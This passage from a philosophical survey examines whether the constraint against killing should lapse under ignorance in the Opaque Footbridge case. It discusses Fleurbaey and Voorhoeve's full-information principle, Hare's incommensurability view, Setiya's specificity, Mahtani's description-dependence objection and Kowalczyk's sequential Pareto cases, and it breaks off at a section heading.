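| Unequal | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | 1 for Adam, 0.65 for Bill |

Teresa gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others. She would choose the equal medicine over the unequal one, although it produces a total of 1.6 rather than 1.65. Now suppose she has to choose between the equal and the risky medicine. The risky medicine has the same result as the unequal one in state 1, and that result with the children's outcomes swapped in state 2. She would prefer the equal medicine if she knew the state, whichever it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it without knowing the state, even though the risky medicine gives both children a better prospect.

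Teresa might want to tell each child's guardian that, given what she knew, the risky medicine was the best she could do for that child. One reply is that a guardian who shares her ignorance is a poor judge of the child's interests, and that an ideal guardian would know what the medicine will actually do. Teresa can't consult such guardians, but she can infer that they would disagree with each other and that she would side with whichever one objected to the risky medicine.

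The principle would not apply if only Adam needed treatment, because the risky medicine would be better for him in state 1 and worse in state 2. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can therefore resist Hare's argument at the same step as the ex post egalitarian.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also assume less than Harsanyi, who assumed that social preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. They assume only that if Teresa would make the same decision in every state, she should make it beforehand. So someone who rejects expected utility but accepts this weaker assumption still cannot combine ex ante Pareto with a constraint.

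### From the worst off to the person on the footbridge

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend concern for the worst off, not constraints, and they note that nobody imposes harm in their simplified cases. Concern for the worst off favors pushing, because giving extra weight to the badly off makes it more important to save the additional life. If Teresa accepted no constraint, the full-information principle would lead her to push. The principle by itself supports neither side, because it only applies to the opaque case whatever one already believes about the transparent one.

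The appeal to guardians is also less helpful on the footbridge. If A, B and C each had a fully informed guardian, one would ask you not to push and two would ask you to push. In the medicines case, Teresa sides with the guardian who objects because his child would end up worse off than the other. On the footbridge, each guardian is trying to save a life, so you can side with the one against the two only if you already accept the constraint.

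It is also unclear whether you should disregard what people want because they lack information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would require Teresa to follow Adam and Bill's wishes even if they were adults, partly because the medicine is hers, so she would not be interfering with any choice they have a right to make. But people do have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. If A, B and C could all ask you to push, they would be giving up their own protection, whereas Adam and Bill have no such right over Teresa's medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that someone whom Adam and Bill had each appointed to promote their expected interests might have good reason to choose the risky medicine. They think Task Force officials are partly in this position, but must also distribute health fairly.

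### Testing the principle

State-by-state reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons fatalistically: either I will die in the raid or I won't, and in both cases I would rather not spend the time in an uncomfortable shelter, so I should ignore the siren. The mistake is to ignore that going to the shelter makes death less likely. To avoid it, we have to divide up the possibilities so that our choice does not affect which one is actual. The constraint-keeper's argument meets this condition, because pushing the lever does not affect how the suitcases were shuffled.

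In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a more famous problem, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. The first drug will partly relieve it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 10, partial relief 9 and death 0, each of the other two drugs has an expected value of 5, so the doctor should prescribe the first. Yet the doctor knows that it is not the best drug and that, with all the facts, they would prescribe a different one.

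This refutes the idea that you should never choose an option you know you would reject if you were fully informed. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve state their principle for two alternatives at a time. The second drug is better than the first if it is the cure and much worse if it is the poison. Neither is better in every state, so the principle does not apply. The same is true of the first drug and the third.

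Jackson's case also can't be rebuilt with only two options. Suppose that in each state either X or Y is better. If X is never the better option, Y is better in every state, so by choosing X you would be certain to choose the worse option. The doctor can sensibly choose a drug that is certain not to be the best only because the best drug differs between states. Since Opaque Footbridge offers only two options, Jackson's case is no objection to the constraint-keeper's argument. It does show that the argument has to rest on comparing the options in each state and can't assume that you should defer to your better-informed self, since you should sometimes do what that self would never do.

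Insider trading is a better counterexample to the third premise as it stands. If you had seen a company's unpublished results, it would be wrong for you to trade its shares, whatever the results were. You have only two options, to buy or not to buy, and you know that buying would be wrong if you had seen the results. But this doesn't make it wrong to buy without having seen them, because the trade would be wrong only for its use of secret knowledge.

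Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve deal with a similar problem in a footnote. In their example, you can go for a run or watch the boat race between Oxford and Cambridge, which you will enjoy only if you don't know who will win. The right comparison is between the run and watching without knowing the winner, both in the case where Oxford wins and in the case where Cambridge wins. It would be a mistake to compare the run with watching a race whose winner you already know. If ignorance changes an option's value, the option's description must include that ignorance, even when we ask how a fully informed person would rank it.

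The first premise of the argument about the suitcases therefore has to be that if A is on the footbridge, it is wrong to push even if you don't know that it is A. Ex post deontologists will accept this, since they think that pushing A is wrong because it kills A to save B and C, and that A's identity is irrelevant. Ex ante deontologists can say that the killing is wrong in the transparent case because you can see that it is against A's interests and do it anyway. On their view, the agent's knowledge is part of what makes the killing wrong, as it is in the share trade. Neither side can use the full-information principle to settle this, since they disagree about what the principle should compare.

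There is a real danger that one could escape the principle in any case by describing the outcomes finely enough, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that some finer descriptions are legitimate. They consider the view that if two people have equal claims to a benefit that only one of them can get, giving each an equal chance makes the result less unfair. On that view, a child who is severely impaired after having had a fair chance of full sight is in a different position from a child who never had one. Teresa should then include this difference in her description of the outcomes, and might choose the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not decide whether the view is correct, but they insist that having had a chance does not compensate the loser for the well-being he missed.

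Ex ante deontologists could similarly include A's earlier 2/3 chance of living in the outcome of the push. They would have to show that this chance makes the killing less wrong, not merely less unfair. A murderer who chooses his victim by a fair lottery avoids favoritism, but the victim's complaint is mainly about the murder. Ex ante deontologists can add that the push, unlike the murder, improved A's chances of living.

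Another weakness of the constraint-keeper's argument is that it requires pushing to be wrong in every state. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the suitcase on the footbridge has enough padding for the person inside to land unhurt. If you knew that it did, most people would say that you should push, so the full-information principle no longer applies. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend it to cases where the options are tied in some states, but not to cases where some states favor one option and some the other. It would be strange if a 1 percent chance of padding removed a constraint that otherwise held. If killing counts as ten deaths, the expected badness of pushing falls only from 10 to 9.9. But this answer weighs a constraint by the probability of violating it, which is a much larger commitment than the simple argument seemed to require, and defenders of constraints disagree about how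 to do it.

### Taking the sugar

The point about two options assumed that one is always better. If the options can be incommensurable, you might know that neither would be better whatever the facts were, and still have a reason to choose one now. Hare (2010) argues in *Take the sugar* that this can happen, starting with attitudes he calls insensitive to sweetening.

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, illustrates the puzzle with two boxes. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a skiing holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday, then adds $20 to the larger box. You have no preference between the holidays, and adding $20 to either one would not change that.

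| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

If you think in terms of prospects, you should take the larger box, because both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday and the larger one adds $20. Hare's Prospectism makes this precise by using every consistent way of filling in your missing preferences. Whatever utilities *u* you assign to the holidays, the larger box has an expected utility of ½*u*(skiing and $20) + ½*u*(beach and $20), which is higher than the regular box's ½*u*(beach) + ½*u*(skiing).

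If you reason state by state, you have no such preference. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing. You have no preference in either case, so you know before looking that if you opened the boxes, you would not prefer the one with the $20.

According to Doody, Hare later replied that any reason for choosing the regular box applies equally to the larger one, which also has the $20. So the choice you would make with full information need not be the right one to make now. If you looked inside, you would have reasons to do with snow or sand for favoring a particular box. Before you look, those reasons don't help you choose between the boxes, but the $20 does.

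Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend Competitiveness, the principle that you may choose an option if, in every state, its result would be no worse than any alternative's. In their example of incommensurable values, your mother is in danger from a flood and your father from an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. This is a small reason to save your father, but it would not lead you to think that you must. Now suppose your parents are in two places, you don't know who is where, and you can rescue only the one in the place you choose. You will receive counselling only if you choose the first place. Competitiveness implies that you may choose either. Hare's reasoning implies that you should choose the first, which seems right to the extent that you can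 no longer say that you are choosing your mother or your father.

Doody compares the larger box without its $20 to the regular box. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so it seems that you should be indifferent between them. Adding the $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed, so you should now prefer it to the regular box. But the contents of the regular box are never worse, by your own preferences, than those of the larger one, so it also seems that you may take the regular box. These claims conflict, so you have to reject at least one. Doody thinks that neither side can expect to persuade the other by appealing to its favorite principle, because the best reason for caring only about prizes and their probabilities is a reason not to care which prize comes up in which state.

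Hare thinks that your reasons to push and to refrain are incommensurable when you know who is on the footbridge. So neither option is better in any state, and when suitcases hide who is there, Competitiveness implies that you may refrain. His claim that you should push in Opaque Footbridge can therefore be right only if you also have to take the $20.

But even if you do, this doesn't refute an ex post deontologist, who thinks that refraining is required in each state, not just as good as pushing. Someone who would prefer the regular box after looking, however the coin had landed, should surely take it, and Hare's theory agrees. Hare can reject the argument for keeping the constraint only because he denies its first premise. An ex ante deontologist accepts that premise as a claim about the transparent case and so needs a different answer. One is that the choice between boxes is about what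 you would prefer to happen, whereas a constraint is about what you may do. Someone who refuses to push the lever may still hope that a gust of wind will topple the suitcase and save two people.

### Setiya on knowing who will die

Kieran Setiya gives a reason why a constraint might weaken when you don't know whom you would be killing. In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, he holds that such ignorance makes a moral difference. He infers from this that reasons are subject to "specificity", meaning that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that there are such reasons.

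Setiya (2018), in *Retrospection*, had already argued for specificity from the rationality of nostalgia, affirmation and regret. Suppose a woman turned down a better job and as a result met the man she married. When she thinks of him, she may be glad she turned it down. But if she had known at the time only that refusing would lead her to someone she would love, this might have given her much less reason to refuse.

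In the footbridge case, specificity would mean that you can rationally give more weight to the fact that pushing will kill A than to the fact that it will kill somebody. In the opaque case, you know only that it will kill somebody. You could then be certain that some fact would be decisive for you if you knew it, without having to treat it as decisive now. If so, the full-information principle is false, and ex ante deontologists can explain why the moral weight of a killing varies with what the agent knows.

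Setiya's idea is incomplete, however. When you learn that A is on the footbridge, you also learn that B and C are on the track, so you can respond more strongly to the particular facts about their deaths too. If all these reasons grew stronger in the same proportion, the balance between them would not change. Setiya may be trying to fill this gap in claiming that reasons about killing and letting die depend on "personal acquaintance", and that a theory of rights must partly be a theory of this relation. Acquaintance would have to strengthen A's claim against being killed more than it strengthens B's and C's claims to be rescued.

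Setiya leaves you free to push or refrain in the opaque case, so he does not go as far as ex ante deontology. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya argues that if you had to push in the opaque case, you would also have to push in the transparent case, which he denies. On his account, you are free to choose because you are weighing each person's interest in survival against the value of their autonomy, and these are incommensurable. He adds that this kind of paternalism is easier to justify toward a relative or close friend.

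This position conflicts with both principles that led to the deadlock, since ex ante Pareto requires you to push and the full-information principle requires you to refrain. But it is compatible with weaker versions of both, on which you *may* do what gives everyone a better prospect and *may* do what you know you would do if you had all the facts. That makes it a natural compromise. Its drawback is that you would do nothing wrong by ignoring A, B and C even if they all begged you to push, although refusing would make nobody safer except whoever happened to be on the footbridge.

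Kowalczyk doubts that autonomy is the explanation. He thinks your duties in Opaque Footbridge would be the same if the suitcases contained children too young to have autonomy, or your own friends and family. The example of the children is persuasive against an explanation that relies on autonomy alone. Setiya could reply that even an infant has a right not to be killed, but he would then have to explain how that right can be incommensurable with the infant's own better chance of living. Kowalczyk's main objection to the view concerns an agent who starts to push and then learns who is on the footbridge.

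Setiya objects to Hare's appeal to incommensurability in the transparent case by imagining that A, B and C are perfect duplicates with exactly similar lives ahead of them. Those lives would not be hard to compare. Saving B would be exactly as good as saving A, and saving C as well would be better, so Hare would have to say that you should push. But Setiya argues that anyone who believes in a constraint will think that pushing A is still just as wrong. Hare might accept that you should push, since he never claimed that constraints were more than tiebreakers, but he could then no longer say that his view explains the ordinary judgment. Kowalczyk notes that Thomson, unlike Setiya, apparently thought in *The Realm of Rights* that it would matter if the people were duplicates.

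Setiya denies that it matters how well you know the people, so acquaintance can't require knowing much about a person. This makes it hard to say why you lack it in the opaque case. You can see the suitcase on the footbridge and point to it, and if the person inside called out, you could talk to them. You would then have met the person you were about to kill, as much as you meet a stranger on the telephone, but you still would not know whether it was A, B or C.

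## Mahtani's objection that prospects depend on how people are described, from 2017

You can think of someone both as A and as the person in the suitcase on the footbridge without knowing that they are the same person. Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that this makes it unclear what it means for pushing to give everyone a better prospect.

Her argument starts from a puzzle about identity that the logician Gottlob Frege raised. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. Someone who didn't know this could rationally believe that Hesperus was in front of them without believing that Phosphorus was, and could give the two claims different probabilities. Since a prospect consists of outcomes and their probabilities, a person's prospect can likewise depend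 on how we describe that person.

### Two descriptions of the same three people

The table gives each person's risk of death in Opaque Footbridge, first by name and then by position.

| Person, as described | Chance of death if you push | Chance of death if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The person on the footbridge | 1 | 0 |
| The person nearer the trolley on the track | 0 | 1 |
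| The person farther from the trolley on the track | 0 | 1 |

Everyone gains from the push when the people are described by name, but when they are described by position, two gain and one goes from certain survival to certain death. You know that each set of descriptions covers the same three people exactly once. The risks also add up to the same totals in both halves of the table, one death if you push and two if you refuse.

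Harman's use of the name "Sam" for whoever is in the gorilla suit illustrates, in one case, how a person's prospects depend on how we describe them. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, concludes more generally that ex ante Pareto is ill defined and gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions count.

Mahtani (2020), in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, uses an example to argue that the way people are described can change the verdict even when their outcomes are uncertain. This answers the worry that the lower half of the table may seem to list only final outcomes, and so to show only the familiar difference between ex ante and ex post. In the example, a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist tells the doctor that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late, but the doctor doesn't know which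 patient is which. A full dose is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and half a dose is worth 4. Giving the full dose to the first arrival is worth 5 on average to both Alice and Belinda, which is more than the 4 each would get if the doctor split it. But it gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones nothing. If the medicine might fail, Ms Smith can expect slightly less than 10 and her outcome is no longer settled, but the two descriptions still lead to different verdicts. Similarly, if there is a 1 percent chance that padding will protect the person on the footbridge, pushing gives that person a 99 percent risk of death, which is a prospect rather than a settled outcome.

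### Which descriptions should count

Allowing only proper names would not solve the problem, because anyone can use a description to introduce a name, as Harman does with "Sam". Even if naming a person requires some contact with them, you can point at the suitcase on the footbridge and name whoever is inside.

Excluding artificial descriptions may not solve the problem, because which descriptions seem artificial can depend on what you know. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight under a sofa, and let "the F" be Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails. "The F" may at first seem too artificial a description for the F's prospects to matter. But Mahtani imagines that someone who has seen the coin shows you photographs of the F and tells you what the F's friends call them. You could end up knowing much more about the F than about Chris or Dom, and "Chris" might then seem to be the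 artificial label. Mahtani doesn't think you should use whichever descriptions you know most about, because learning some frivolous fact about a person could then change what you are required to do, and people could manipulate you by choosing what to tell you. In any case, "the person on the footbridge" is not an artificial description, and it picks out the person whom a constraint is supposed to protect.

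A more technical proposal is to count only descriptions that pick out the same person in every state. "A" seems to pass this test and "the person on the footbridge" to fail it. Mahtani replies that the states in a decision table are possibilities that the agent can't rule out. An agent who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name has to consider some states in which Orwell is Blair and others in which he isn't, so the two names can't both pick out the same person in every state. Saying that one of them does already favors one way of identifying people.

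We could also choose the descriptions that mention people's most relevant characteristics, but deciding which characteristics are relevant is a moral choice. Ex ante Pareto was attractive because it seemed to require only concern for each person's prospects. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani more modestly recommends that policymakers ask how they are describing people and whether another description would change their decision.

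An ex ante deontologist, who thinks you should push only in the opaque case, can't just insist that people be described by name. Suppose the suitcases are made of glass. You can see three frightened strangers and have a list of their names, but you don't know who is who. When they are described by name, pushing still halves everyone's risk. Yet this is plainly a version of Transparent Footbridge, and it would be absurd if you had to push because you couldn't match the names to the faces. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, makes a similar point about dividing a benefit between Alice and Belinda. He agrees with Mahtani that uncertainty about their surnames can't make it better to give everything to one of them.

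### Some descriptions or all of them

These conflicts also arise in ordinary cases. Mahtani's trick with the coin works whenever there is more than one person and the agent is uncertain about something, even something unrelated to the decision. Almost every policy choice therefore has rival sets of descriptions. She considers two ways to define ex ante Pareto without choosing among these sets.

On what Mahtani calls the subvaluationist reading, one option is better for everyone if it gives everyone a better prospect under at least one set of descriptions. This makes the principle far too strong. Suppose you know that A is on the footbridge, and someone has rolled a die out of your sight. Let X be A if the die shows 1 or 2, B if it shows 3 or 4, and C if it shows 5 or 6. Let Y be B, C or A on the same rolls, and let Z be C, A or B. X, Y and Z each have a 1/3 chance of being A, so each has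 a 1/3 chance of death if you push and a 2/3 chance if you refuse. The principle would therefore require you to push in Transparent Footbridge. The same method can spread the total benefits of any option evenly over a set of descriptions, so in nearly all cases this reading requires whatever produces the greatest expected total. Mahtani compares this to Harsanyi's impartial observer, except that it doesn't ask anyone to choose in imagined ignorance. She rejects the reading because only someone who was already a utilitarian would accept it.

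Mahtani prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which an option is better for everyone only if it is better for each of them under every set of descriptions. Pushing in Opaque Footbridge fails this test because it is worse for the person described as "the person on the footbridge".

The same is true of any act that is certain to kill somebody who would otherwise have lived. We can always describe that person as the one the act will kill, and under that description the act is against their interest. So the revised principle can never conflict with a constraint against killing one person to save others. It still has some force, most clearly when everyone would share the same fate, so that nobody loses for others to gain. For instance, if a coin toss will give Harry and Ian either 9 each or nothing each, the gamble is better for both than a certain 4.

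If this is the right reading, ex ante Pareto does not apply in Opaque Footbridge, so ex post deontologists no longer have to reject the principle and ex ante deontologists have no reason to make an exception in that case. This would not show that pushing is wrong, since a permissivist could still say that one death is better than two.

But the revised principle also fails to support many choices that seem easy. Bovens describes a medicine that would do almost no good if a doctor split it between Alice and Belinda. Tossing a coin for the full dose gives each of them a much better prospect. But if we call whoever will win the toss Ms Lucky and the other patient Ms Unlucky, the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky, who would have got a tiny benefit from half a dose. The revised principle therefore no longer supports the coin toss. Nor does it still support Frick's preferred vaccine, because we can describe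 some children as those the vaccine will fail to save.

In *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani accepts that the revised principle applies less often than one would expect, but she argues that we can't go back to the old one because it is incoherent. Her book *The Objects of Credence* (2024) bases this on the broader thesis that the probabilities we assign always concern things under some description. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, she still recommends a revision inspired by supervaluationism.

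Her reading has a stranger result when only one person has anything at stake. Suppose a risky treatment would leave Martha at 9 or at 0 with equal probability, and a safe one would leave her at 4. Neil will be at 15 whatever happens. The risky treatment gives Martha an expected 4.5. But let H\* be Neil if the risky treatment would work and Martha if it would not. H\* can expect 7.5 from the risky treatment and 9.5 from the safe one, so there is at least one set of descriptions under which the risky treatment is not better. It is hard to believe that Neil's existence should affect which treatment Martha's doctor chooses.

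The same problem affects Hare's buttons, which move people one at a time to a second track. Pressing *a* halves A's risk and makes no difference to B or C. But it raises the risk of death from 0 to 1/3 for whoever starts on the first footbridge, since that person might be A. Hare can avoid this by applying his one-person principle only to the people a choice affects. You know that button *a* affects only A, so any description that you know fits the affected person gives the same prospect. This leaves his first premise intact. It is less clear whether he can still conclude that pressing all three buttons is good for everyone, because then everyone is affected and the choice of descriptions matters again. He could instead argue only that you should press each button and therefore all of them, without claiming that the combination is better for everyone.

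### A familiar problem in the logic of knowledge

Kowalczyk notes that Harman, Hare and Setiya discuss similar puzzles, but he is "relatively untroubled" by Mahtani's version. He thinks it resembles a well-known puzzle in quantified epistemic logic, the study of reasoning about what someone knows of particular individuals, and should have a similar solution. He and Johan Gustafsson develop this reply in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025).

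A typical solution limits what we can infer from a claim about everyone. Suppose you know that one of your three friends has gone abroad, but not which one. It is true of each friend that, for all you know, he or she is at home. It does not follow that, for all you know, the friend who has gone abroad is at home. You could infer that only if you knew who had gone abroad. Likewise, pushing can lower each person's risk without lowering the risk of "the person on the footbridge", because you don't know who that is.

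However, what counts as knowing who someone is can vary with context. If two playing cards lie face down and you know only that the ace of hearts wins, you know which card wins when asked about its suit, but not when asked about its position. Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic* builds this into the logic with "conceptual covers", which are different ways of identifying each member of a group. A claim about everyone can then be true when we identify people by name but false when we identify them by position.

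This makes ex ante Pareto coherent but leaves open how to identify people when someone's life is at stake. A defender of the constraint can say that positions matter, because what you do to someone depends on where they are. A supporter of pushing needs a reason to identify people by name rather than by position, and that reason must not also apply to the strangers in glass suitcases.

One possible reason is that we should consider people as they think of themselves. In Opaque Footbridge, each person can ask, "How likely am I to die?", and pushing halves that probability. This is true even of the person on the footbridge, who doesn't know they are there. Mahtani uses a related idea in her book to decide whose opinions we should defer to. As Bovens explains it, you should defer to someone under a description only if learning that they fit it would not change their opinion on the matter. Learning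 that they were on the footbridge would change someone's opinion of their chances if you pushed.

This proposal also gives the right answer about the glass suitcases if the strangers are awake. They can see where they are, so the one on the footbridge would think pushing was bad for them. But the proposal runs into difficulty if all three fell asleep before anyone put them into the suitcases. None of them has any idea where they are, so by this standard pushing seems to be in the interest of each, even though you can see whom you would kill. Few people who accept a constraint in Transparent Footbridge would think it lapses because the victim is asleep. One could require the agent to be ignorant too, but you don't know the sleepers' names, so we would again have to explain why that isn't the relevant kind of ignorance.

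On this reply, the argument against refusing to push still works, but it needs an additional moral premise about how to identify people. The premise is quite plausible when A, B and C are your friends and you know nothing about the person on the footbridge except where they are. It is less plausible when the three are strangers and "A" is only a name on a list.

### Chances that do not depend on descriptions

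Kowalczyk also suggests defining prospects by objective chance, the kind of chance that Steuwer uses to discount complaints. A person's objective chance is normally the same however we refer to them. Suppose a random draw will give a prize to Alice or Bob, and we use "Lucky" as a name for whoever will win. We can be certain that Lucky will win. But if Lucky is Alice, then Lucky's chance of winning is Alice's chance, which is 1/2.

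In her reply to the philosopher Richard Bradley, Mahtani draws much the same contrast between claims about chance and claims about what someone believes. She also argues that chances should not reflect what we can know from the meanings of words alone, because every truth would then have a chance of 1, including truths about a future that is still unsettled. Someone who uses objective chance to avoid her puzzle therefore has good reason not to let chances reflect such knowledge.

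As on Steuwer's view, the timing of the shuffle then matters. The table compares the original case with a variant. In the variant, you must make an irrevocable decision now about whether to set the lever to move in an hour, and a truly random device will shuffle the suitcases before it moves.

| Case | A's chance of death if you push or set the lever | A's chance of death if you don't |
|---|---|---|
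| Already shuffled, A on the footbridge | 1 | 0 |
| Already shuffled, A on the track | 0 | 1 |
| Random shuffle still to come | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The objective version of ex ante Pareto therefore doesn't require you to push in the original case, so using it to answer Mahtani means giving up the argument about that case that started the dispute.

If the shuffle has not yet happened, the objection does not weaken the argument. Setting the lever halves everyone's objective chance of death, whatever we call them. If "Sam" names whoever will end up on the footbridge, then Sam is A, B or C, and at the time you decide, setting the lever gives Sam a 2/3 chance of survival. Harman pointed out that killing Sam in Hare's case would not give Sam such a chance. An ex post deontologist can still refuse to set the lever, perhaps because Kamm is right that nobody may treat people as available for this purpose.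 But they can't claim to be protecting someone whose prospects are already worse if the lever is set.

The objective version is harder to accept as a general principle. In one of Mahtani's examples, you must choose for Ethan, the only person involved, between 4 units of well-being for certain and a gamble that gives him 7 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The gamble is worth 3.5 on average, so if you care about Ethan you should choose the certain 4. But if the coin has already landed heads out of sight, the gamble's objective chance of giving him 7 is 1, so the objective version implies that you should take it. You can't know that the coin landed heads, so taking the gamble would be reckless even if Ethan got the 7.

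One could judge prospects by the available evidence when only one person is affected and by objective chance when several are. But this would make it harder to rely on Hare's button case when the suitcases have already been shuffled. Given the evidence, each press is good for the person it moves, but in terms of objective chance, the three presses together are certain to kill a particular person who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who judges the group's prospects by objective chance still has to explain to A, B and C why the evidence that was enough for each of them separately is not enough when you press all three buttons.

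## Kowalczyk's case against constraints that lapse under ignorance, 2022

If prospects depend on evidence, they can change while you are acting. Opaque Footbridge becomes Transparent Footbridge as soon as A, B and C look out of their suitcases. An ex ante deontologist, who thinks you should push only in the opaque case, must then tell you not to push. Kowalczyk argues that this makes the view unacceptable when you have more than one decision to make.

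Kowalczyk's main premise is sequential Pareto, the principle that one may not follow a course of action that is certain to have the same outcome as another available course except that someone is worse off. It resembles a principle in Gustafsson's *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle* (2015), on which it is wrong to knowingly perform a series of acts whose outcome is worse for everyone than that of another series. Kowalczyk's principle applies even if only one person is worse off, as long as nothing else differs. If two courses of action involve the same deaths and killings, even someone who cares about more than people's welfare seems to have no reason to accept that loss.

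### Case One

It is 12:00, and you don't know who is in which suitcase, but everyone will look out by 13:00. The trolley will reach the footbridge at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so you can topple the suitcase only if you start pushing now and continue until the trolley arrives. If you stop at 13:00, whoever is on the footbridge will see you, realize how close they came to a terrible death, and suffer mild trauma. You can also walk away now.

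The table shows what happens if A is on the footbridge. If it is B or C, the names change places.

| Course of action | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away at 12:00 | Lives | Die |
| Start pushing, stop at 13:00 | Lives with a mild trauma | Die |
| Start pushing and continue | Dies | Live |

At 12:00, pushing to the end would give each person a 1/3 chance of death, compared with 2/3 if you walk away, so ex ante deontology implies that you should start. At 13:00 you see that A is on the footbridge. Pushing is now against A's interest, so the constraint applies again and you should stop. B and C die, as they would have if you had walked away, and A suffers the trauma without anyone being saved.

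Kowalczyk objects that you predictably abandon your own decision, which seems irrational, and that someone else suffers for it, which seems immoral. It is fine to change course because of new information, as when a doctor stops a treatment after a test reveals an allergy. But the doctor doesn't know beforehand what the test will reveal, whereas you know at 12:00 that you will stop at 13:00 whoever you see. The constraint doesn't excuse you either, because you wouldn't have killed anyone by walking away.

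### Taking your later refusal into account

An ex ante deontologist could reply that you should not start pushing if you know you will stop. This is sophisticated choice, which Frick's decomposition test resembles. Starting and then stopping leaves each person with a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of surviving with a trauma, while walking away leaves each with the same chance of death and a 1/3 chance of surviving unharmed. A sophisticated ex ante deontologist therefore walks away and satisfies sequential Pareto.

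She still leaves everyone with twice the risk they would have faced if she had pushed to the end. Under a principle Gustafsson (2021) uses in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, a plan is wrong if another feasible plan would give each person higher expected well-being, so this is wrong too. But a defender of constraints can point out that walking away spares whoever is on the footbridge. Kowalczyk needs a case in which looking ahead makes somebody worse off and nobody better off.

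In Case Two the lever is well oiled, but you can't leave before 13:00. You can push at 12:00, or wait until everyone has looked out and then decide. If you push at 12:00, the two survivors will hear an extra hour of agonized screaming from whoever was on the footbridge, and will suffer a mild trauma. In the table, A is again on the footbridge.

| Course of action | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Push at 12:00 | Dies | Live with a mild trauma |
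| Wait, push at 13:00 | Dies | Live |
| Wait, do not push | Lives | Die |

The sophisticated agent knows that if she waits, she will refuse to push at 13:00. Waiting therefore gives each person a 2/3 chance of death, while pushing now gives each a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of surviving with a trauma. If the trauma is mild enough, pushing now is in everyone's interest, so she pushes. But she still violates sequential Pareto, because if she had waited and pushed at 13:00, the same person would have died and the other two would have escaped the trauma.

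The trauma doesn't have to be very mild. Let *d* be how bad death is and *t* how bad the trauma is. Each person's expected harm is *d*/3 + 2*t*/3 if the agent pushes at 12:00 and 2*d*/3 if she waits, so pushing is better whenever *t* is less than *d*/2. The view could require her to inflict on each of two survivors a harm almost half as bad as death, just so that she acts before she knows who is where. With six people, the limit on *t* rises to 4*d*/5. Kowalczyk's comparison also leaves out the person who screams, for whom an early push is presumably worse as well.

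### Avoiding information

In effect, the agent chooses at 12:00 whether to push immediately or find out who is where before deciding. She pushes immediately because the information would stop her from pushing later. Kowalczyk thinks it is irrational and immoral to avoid relevant information to someone else's detriment. The blog post *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* defends his argument and asks whether you should also poke your eyes out to avoid such information.

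Free information normally can't make a decision worse on average, because you can always ignore it and do what you would have done without it. Kowalczyk cites a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good as the classic source on this. He allows that avoiding information may be rational when learning is risky, for instance because the evidence could make something bad look unlikely when it is true. But seeing A on the footbridge is not misleading.

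The ex ante deontologist could answer that she risks acquiring a duty. Someone who wants to trade a company's shares may sensibly decline to read its unpublished results, because it would be wrong to trade after reading them. An example in Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* suggests a more general principle. Suppose that next Sunday you will be able to make the broadcaster David Attenborough's lunch much tastier by snapping your fingers. On the Monday before, a friend who hates nature documentaries asks you to promise not to do it. You could still snap your fingers after promising, but you would have a reason not to. Attenborough's lunch therefore seems to give you some reason not to make the promise. Similarly, if waiting would give the agent a reason not to push, the lives that pushing would save give her a reason not to wait.

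This makes her behavior easier to understand, but only if the knowledge creates a duty. In the other two examples, we can say why going ahead would be wrong. Trading on secret results is unfair to other investors, and breaking the promise would wrong the friend. A can object when A looks out of the suitcase, but A's life was also at stake at 12:00. The ex ante deontologist has to explain why seeing A makes it wrong to kill A at 13:00, when an hour earlier she was willing to kill A and make the survivors suffer.

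Kowalczyk also considers the objection that the agent should judge people's prospects by the best available information, including information she will soon have. He replies that it matters that she doesn't have it yet, and suggests a version of Case Two in which the information doesn't even exist yet. At 12:00 the agent can commit to pushing at 13:00 or leave the decision until then, and an indeterministic mechanism shuffles the suitcases in between. Committing halves everyone's objective chance of death, so people who measure prospects by objective chance face the same difficulty if committing slightly harms the survivors. But this version looks less like information avoidance, because an agent who commits before the shuffle isn't avoiding any existing fact about who will end up where. People likewise buy insurance before they know who will need it. The main objection is then that the survivors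 suffer needlessly.

### Whether the better plan is available

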